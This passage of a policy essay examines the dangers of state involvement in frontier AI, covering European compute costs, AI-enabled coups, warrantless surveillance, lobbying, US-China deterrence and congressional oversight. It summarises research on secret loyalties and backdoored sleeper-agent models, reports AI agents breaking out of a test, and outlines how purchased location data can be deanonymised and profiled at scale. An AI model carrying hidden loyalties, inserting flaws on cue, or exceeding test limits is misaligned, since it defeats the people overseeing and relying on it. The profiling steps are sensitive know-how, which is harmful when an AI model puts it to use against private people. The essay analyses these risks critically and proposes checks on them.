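| One leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

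At these prices, the EU's €20 billion would buy about one leading cluster in 2028. A coalition of rich countries could afford that. But the estimates leave out salaries and cover only one training run, while a developer needs many experiments for each success. The Blueprint mentions in its notes that Amodei expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, at least four times its own figure for that year.

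The starting point for clusters also looks low. The Blueprint uses the $3 billion of hardware behind xAI's Grok 3, but Pilz and colleagues estimated that the whole of Colossus cost $7 billion by March 2025. The same growth rate would then give:

$7 billion × 1.9³ ≈ $48 billion in 2028

That is still less than France and Germany together spend on defence in a year, so the project would depend on political will. It would be very hard to defend to voters if the first model came out a year late and worse than ChatGPT.

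Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership doesn't have to match American spending. They point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came close to the frontier with less money, and suggest focusing on reliable models for hospitals, banks and governments. DeepSeek has since become a weaker example. In 2026 it raised about as much as the EU had committed to its gigafactories, and it began looking for investors largely because it needed more compute.

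The claim about talent is weaker still. The Blueprint reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes a French researcher who has lived in California for twenty years and has no wish to return. Citations also reflect past academic work more than the ability to train a large model today. High salaries and an attractive mission would bring some people back, but the figure doesn't help predict how many.

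Chips are the most serious problem for independence. The Blueprint acknowledges in its notes that getting enough compute means using American processors in practice, and that its plans assume continued access to them. The United States could therefore stop a project whose main purpose is to make its members less dependent on the United States. The members would have some leverage if they included chip suppliers such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

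Speed is another difficulty. CERN and Airbus are encouraging precedents, but the Blueprint also lists ITER, an international fusion reactor that governments agreed to build in 2006 and that is now due to start operating in 2034. To avoid such delays, the Blueprint proposes letting appointed managers run the project with little interference. But governments that have each paid billions may soon interfere, especially over which country gets the data centre.

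Free open-weight models are the obvious alternative. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that a government holding the weights has more secure control than one renting a model, because no supplier can take the weights back. The Blueprint estimates that open models lag by three months in some abilities and by more than six months overall. Most ministries could accept either lag.

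The Blueprint answers that the supply of free models may stop. It predicted that governments would block the release of open weights once the models became dangerous enough, and China's draft export limits suggest this concern was justified. Weights a country had already downloaded would slowly become outdated, and a country with no experience training large models would find it hard to replace them.

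A coalition with enough money could probably train a model about a year behind the best American ones. The Blueprint doesn't show that such a coalition could stay at the frontier, which it says would probably take significantly more investment. A smaller project might still be worth paying for, because the members could train a good model every year or two, keep the engineers who know how to do it, and have something to fall back on if Washington or Beijing cut them off.

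## What dangers does state involvement create, and what could check them?

A government that tests, buys and restricts frontier models can protect the public from them, but its officials might also use AI to hold on to power unlawfully, watch citizens or reward political friends. Their preparations may also frighten rival states into making similar ones.

### Replacing the people a ruler needs

Rulers have always needed soldiers, police officers and clerks to carry out orders such as arresting a parliament or firing on a crowd, and in a crisis many of those people refuse. In August 1991 members of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back, and lawmakers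 got inside and voted against the decree within three hours.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper for Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this protection. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems learn to do most of the work of officials, analysts, hackers and eventually soldiers.
2. Governments replace people with these systems because they are cheaper and faster. Nobody needs to be planning a coup at this stage.
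3. A head of state, a general or a company boss gets the systems to obey him personally. He could demand this openly, have engineers train in a secret loyalty, or keep the most capable models to himself.
4. He now needs far fewer people, so far fewer have a chance to refuse.

Suppose, for illustration, that each person whose help a plot needs has a 5% chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that everyone goes along is about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰) if the plot needs 100 people, but about 60% (0.95¹⁰) if it needs ten. Real people watch each other before they decide, so the true figures would differ, but a smaller plot is still much safer for the plotters.

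There is some evidence that secret loyalties are possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. But inserting a flaw on cue is much simpler than serving one person throughout a coup. The first step is also far from complete, since no army is known to have robots that could hold a capital city.

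A coup plotter would also have to trust the AI to obey. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and systems that ignore the limits of a test might also disobey a dictator. This could deter a careful plotter, but people who attempt coups often take enormous risks, and a failed attempt might leave the AI systems under nobody's control.

Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and several institutions to share control over powerful systems. They also want outside experts to check models for secret loyalties, which can work if the experts get enough access. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only use the model as a customer would.

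Refusals are harder to get right because during a coup people usually disagree about what the law says. Yoon claimed the constitution allowed his decree. A model that always obeys the president would have helped him, but a model that decides for itself which government is legitimate has a power nobody gave it. The US government may also resist refusals, since a federal appeals court has accepted that those trained into Claude could justify excluding Anthropic from Pentagon work. Congress could avoid some of these problems by listing a few acts that every government model must refuse to help with, such as using troops to stop Congress from meeting.

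### Surveillance within the law

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about a GPS tracker on a suspect's car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following one person around the clock took a team of officers. Computers made it easy to collect records, but someone still had to read them, which an AI model can now do.

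The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. Some agencies think the ruling does not apply to data that anyone can buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data without warrants, and that it had searched the American portion of that data five times in two and a half years.

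Suppose an agency buys a year of location records for a million phones. The broker got them from weather and game apps, and they contain advertising codes instead of names. The agency could then do the following:

1. Software finds where each phone spends the night, which is usually its owner's home.
2. It matches the address with property records to get a name.
3. It lists the places the owner visits regularly, such as a mosque, a clinic or a union office.
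4. A model writes a profile of each person and answers questions such as which civil servants have met a certain journalist.

Removing names from location data gives little protection. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found in *Unique in the Crowd* (2013) that knowing where someone was at four different times was enough to single out 95% of the people in a dataset of 1.5 million.

If an analyst needs four hours to profile one person, profiling a million people takes 4 million hours, or a year's work for 2,000 analysts. At $150,000 each, the analysts would cost $300 million. A model might process 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for each profile. At $5 per million tokens, that is 10 cents a person, or $100,000 for a million people. These prices are illustrative, but when a search is 3,000 times cheaper, officials no longer need a serious crime to justify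 its cost. The number of mistakes also grows with scale. If the software gets 1% of the names wrong, it produces 10,000 false profiles.

China shows what a state can do with such profiles. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) examined a police app in Xinjiang that flagged people for lawful behaviour, such as having little to do with their neighbours. In the United States, Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026) reports that 27 House Democrats wrote to twelve Department of Homeland Security contractors in November 2026, including Palantir, Clearview AI and LexisNexis, to ask about their contracts and data handling. The letter shows that lawmakers are worried, not that the department did anything illegal.

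A warrant rule can make an exception for emergencies, such as when a quick search might find a kidnapped child. Agencies also have the power to arrest people, which advertisers lack, though agencies can fairly object that advertisers and private investigators buy the same records. The House passed a bill in April 2024 that would have required a court order for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would not have stopped agencies from combining records they already hold, such as tax and immigration files. Guarding against that would require agencies to log every search and let an outside body inspect the logs. The obvious candidate is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, but President Trump removed its Democratic members in January 2025, which left it without a quorum.

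### Money, jobs and political loyalty

OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, almost seven times as much as the year before. Campaign contributions are much larger. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation, raised $125 million in 2025, with large contributions from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law on frontier AI. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to a group that supports Trump. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stricter rules.

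These sums are small for the industry. The $125 million is about 0.04% of what private investors put into American AI companies in 2025. A group can also have an effect without winning many elections, because other politicians notice whom it attacks.

Companies can also give to a president's favourite projects. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Palantir were on the White House's list of donors to Trump's new ballroom. Senator Richard Blumenthal wants to investigate whether donors got anything in return, according to The Irish Times' *Democrats signal plan to investigate corruption claims against Trump administration* (2026). One senior Republican told the same reporters he had seen no evidence of corruption.

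People also move between government and AI companies. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, a few months after he stopped running the NSA. A year later, the US Army made executives from OpenAI, Meta and Palantir lieutenant colonels in its reserve. The danger is that officials go easy on companies that used to employ them or might hire them next. But governments need people who understand AI, and a ban on hiring from industry would leave officials even more dependent on what companies tell them.

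Government pressure on companies can be harder to resist. An executive order of July 2025 told agencies to buy only models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality", which lets officials punish companies whose models give answers they dislike. The measures against Anthropic went further, and a federal judge found that the government had taken them in retaliation for criticism.

Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia in November 2026 after the New York Times reported that he had had an affair with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that secrets had leaked, and China called the spying accusations a smear, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump then pushed the board to take Huang back, and it did.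 Hendrix and Jackson record that the board said it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government", and that both Republicans and Democrats demanded to know from whom.

Whether or not Huang did anything wrong, a chief executive who owes his job to a president cannot easily disagree with him. Huang also sits on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which the Super Intelligence Force asked to assess the risks of AI.

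AI companies spend campaign money against each other, which makes it less worrying where they disagree, as on regulation, but not where they all want the same thing, such as cheap electricity or government contracts. Federal law already bars contractors from giving money to candidates for Congress or the presidency, but their executives can still donate personally, and the ban doesn't cover donations to projects such as the White House ballroom. Congress could close some of these gaps and require a waiting period before officials join companies they have supervised. To protect companies from political punishment, it could require written reasons for any penalty and have a career official decide on it, instead of the person negotiating the contract.

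### How rivalry feeds itself

American officials see a Chinese state fund buying shares in DeepSeek and Chinese army units asking for its models. They conclude that Chinese developers serve the military, and they restrict chip exports. Chinese officials see Claude helping to choose targets in Iran and Anthropic's engineers working at the NSA, and they conclude the same about American developers. Each government then ties its own developers more closely to the state, which confirms the other's suspicions.

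The suspicions are partly correct, because both armed forces want frontier AI. But each government can easily mistake the other's defensive measures for preparation to attack. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the United States tightened its chip controls again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent compute. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

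Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, think fear of sabotage could also keep the peace by deterring states from racing for a decisive advantage in AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state seemed about to gain such an advantage, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with spies and hackers and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. To make the arrangement more stable, the three suggest that states explain what would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections.

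The logic is fairly simple. A state gains from sabotage if

*s* × *q* × *L* > *C*

where *s* is the chance that sabotage works, *q* is the chance that the rival's project would otherwise succeed, *L* is the loss if it does, and *C* is the cost of retaliation. With *s* = 0.5, *L* = 100 and *C* = 10, sabotage pays if *q* is above 20%. A government that puts *q* at 5% will wait, and one that puts it at 30% will attack. Since *q* is only an estimate, a false rumour about a secret military project could start a war.

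Critics have focused on this uncertainty. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss progress that comes from better methods. Peter Wildeford pointed out in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that a missile launch makes it clear when to respond, and that AI has no equivalent event. Sabotage might also only delay a project if copies of the model weights survive.

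Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that nuclear deterrence also worked with unclear red lines, but a nuclear power had less reason to strike first because it could destroy an attacker even after being hit. A state that waits too long to stop a superintelligence project may not get another chance, so nervous governments have a reason to act early. This makes the theory a better argument for inspections than for threats.

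The United States and China have started talking about these risks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

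After the summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond a 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent did not define "major" or explain how either side would check compliance. A system like Maven would probably comply, because an officer approves each strike, even if the approval is quick.

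The incident channel may be more useful. If an American developer's agents escaped from a test and shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing could easily mistake it for an attack. A quick explanation might prevent retaliation, provided American officials had found out what happened and Chinese officials believed them. Chinese officials would also have to take the call. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

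### Who can see a classified use?

Congress, courts, inspectors general and journalists can all uncover misuse of AI, but secrecy limits each of them in a different way.

| Who | What they can learn | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees in Congress | Secret briefings and documents | Agencies choose much of what they mention, and members can't tell the public |
| Courts | Internal emails and memos, if somebody sues | The government can withhold state secrets, and victims often don't know they are victims |
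| Inspectors general (watchdogs inside agencies) | Classified records and interviews with staff | A president can try to remove them |
| The press | Whatever sources are willing to reveal | Sources risk prosecution, and reporters often can't check their claims |

Courts work best when the injured party knows what happened. Anthropic could sue because Hegseth announced his measures publicly, and the case made months of private emails public. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists who believed the government was intercepting their communications could not sue, because they could not show that it was. Someone profiled by a model from purchased data would face the same problem.

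Inspectors general have the best access, but they are vulnerable. Trump dismissed about seventeen of them in January 2025. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not give them their jobs back. The defence secretary can also stop his department's inspector general from pursuing certain secret matters, but must then tell Congress why.

Most of what the public knows about Mythos at the NSA came from anonymous sources. Reporting on the Pentagon became harder in October 2025, when most major news organisations gave up their passes to the building rather than accept new rules for reporters.

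AI could make some oversight easier. An AI system can record exactly what an analyst asks and what it answers, which is far more reliable than someone's memory of a meeting. But the developer usually can't see those records on a classified network, so Congress would have to require agencies to keep them and show them to inspectors.

### What the November elections have changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 but don't take over until 3 January 2027. By 23 November they had 258 of the 435 House seats, with four races undecided, and earlier counts gave them at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats, according to The National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). On those counts, they will be 32 votes short of overriding a veto in the House and 13 short in the Senate, so new limits on military AI will need either Trump's signature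 or many Republican votes.

The new Democratic majority in the House will find it easier to demand evidence. Under the current rules, the chair of the House Oversight Committee only has to consult the other party before issuing a subpoena. CBS News' *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years* explains that Democrats could also withhold money from Trump's priorities until officials testify. Senator Mark Kelly wants to see the target list from the Iran war, which could reveal much about how the military used Maven. Senator Blumenthal wants to know who controls Starshield, SpaceX's satellite network for government customers.

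The White House has already responded with an executive order, which Trump signed on 20 November. It requires federal contractors to report any request from Congress about their government work. They must also "abide by any instructions" to withhold communications that officials consider privileged, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026). Contractors that disobey could lose their contracts and be barred from new ones. That week, the White House counsel told agencies to get his office's approval before agreeing to testify, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026).

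Presidents of both parties have withheld some communications from Congress so that their advisers could speak freely. This order lets agencies claim that protection for messages held by tens of thousands of companies. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX all have agreements to supply AI for classified networks, so the developers best informed about military AI have the most to lose by discussing it.

The order doesn't override Congress's subpoena power, according to law firms cited in MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions*. But it sets no deadline for officials to decide what a company may hand over, so they could delay. It is also unclear whether the order covers export licences, which the government used to take Fable 5 offline. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law, called the order "clearly unconstitutional" in FedScoop's *Government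 contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. She added that whistleblower law does not protect a contractor from losing its work for answering Congress.

Courts will probably have to settle the matter, and they are slow. House Democrats subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, but he did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office. A similar delay would take up the new Congress's entire two-year term.
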